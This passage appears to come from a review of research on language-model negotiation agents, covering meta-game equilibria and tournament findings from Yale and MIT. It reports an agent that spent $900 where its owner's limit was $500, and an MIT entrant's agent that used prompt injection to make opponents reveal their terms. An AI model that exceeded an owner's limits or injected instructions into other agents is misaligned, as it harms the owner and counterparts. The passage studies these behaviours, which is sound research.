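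An agent's average result in a tournament depends on its opponents. In the Yale tournament, o3 got 88.4% of the gains when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 67.7% when it sold to a copy of itself. If every owner switched to o3, there would be no easy opponents left, and an owner who bought and sold equally often would get half of the gains on average, just as they would if everyone used DeepSeek V3.

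Game theorists deal with this by treating the choice of agent as a game of its own, often called a meta-game, and looking for an equilibrium, a mix of agents from which no owner would gain by switching. Suppose that two agents divide a set of items that they value differently. Two cooperative agents each take what they value most and score 8. A tough agent scores 10 against a cooperative one, which is left with 4. Two tough agents often fail to agree and average 3 each. If a fraction $p$ of all agents is tough, the two kinds do equally well when

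$$3p + 10(1 - p) = 4p + 8(1 - p),$$

which gives $p = 2/3$. The average score is then about 5.3, well below the 8 that everyone would get in a cooperative market.

In this example, the tough agent would win a tournament of mostly cooperative entrants, but the cooperative agent would win if more than two thirds of the entrants were tough, even though neither agent bargained differently. The MIT competition's result for warmth therefore applies to the mix of prompts that people submitted in early 2025, and the same prompts might rank differently against a different mix of opponents.

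### False claims, hidden instructions and bad deals

The holder in the extraction game faces honest requests, but other agents may have to deal with lies, pressure or tricks. A model's average earnings also may not show how it behaves. *PieArena* (2026) compared language-model negotiators on deception, accurate arithmetic, following instructions and how others perceived them, and found differences between models that were not visible from their deals alone.

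Pressure can push an agent into a deal that it should refuse. In the Yale tournament, the firmness that earned o3 good prices also led some sellers to accept a loss. In 200 of the tournament's cases, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so any deal would hurt at least one side. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%, while a second o3 as the seller never did. With any other model as the buyer, sellers took a loss in less than 0.5% of negotiations on average.

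Some agents don't keep to their owner's limits. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent bought one for $900.

The most direct trick in the MIT competition was prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a message so that the model reading it obeys. One participant's agent used it to make opponents reveal the terms they were prepared to offer. When an opponent then offered less than those terms, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a question borrowed from a well-known negotiation guide. The agent was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its opponents were. The opposing agents gave these satisfaction ratings, which correlated at 0.58 with ratings by people.

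In this case the agent that decides gives up its advantage before it decides, because its values are no longer private and the other side can offer the worst terms it would accept. Such knowledge only helps an agent that uses it. In the price game of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed side conceded and did worse than the other side.

The agent that earned the most points in the two contract exercises was prompted to prepare by reasoning about both sides' priorities and possible concessions, and to keep this reasoning hidden. Its opponents were the second most satisfied in the competition.

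### The proposer's skill or the other side's disposition

Sadab and colleagues conclude that the agent receiving a request decides the outcome, while Bergemann and colleagues emphasise the strategy of the agent making offers, although the two groups' figures differ less than their conclusions do.

In the extraction game, changing the holder moved the average transfer by as much as 84 percentage points, and changing the requester moved it by 25. In the Yale table, changing the seller moved the average split by 27 points, and changing the buyer moved it by 23. The two sides therefore mattered about equally in the Yale game, where both could make offers and both would lose something without a deal. The holder probably dominated the extraction game largely because it lost nothing by refusing.

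The instruction to keep the money also contributes to the results. Some of the variance between holders may come from how strictly each model obeys it, as Sadab and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test a neutral prompt.

Asking and deciding are not fully separate skills in a price negotiation. A buyer that holds out against a high opening price is also setting up its next offer, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor results as a buyer could come from weakness at either skill. When the rules separate the two roles, an agent's role can matter more than its skill or disposition, as it did for GPT-5.1 under full information when only one side could make an offer.

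A barter agent asks for the other side's goods and decides whether to part with its own. If it refuses a swap, it forgoes whatever it would have gained, so barter is closer to the price game than to the appeal for charity. Barter also leaves room for a skill that neither game measures, finding a larger trade. In the supply contracts of Liang and Xu, where agents can also increase the total, stronger models realised more of the possible gains.

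Researchers could easily repeat the breakdown by requester, holder and pairing with swaps. For each trade, they would need to calculate both the total gain and how the agents divided it. A model's partner might well affect the division much more than the total, or the reverse, and measuring only the money transferred would not separate these effects.
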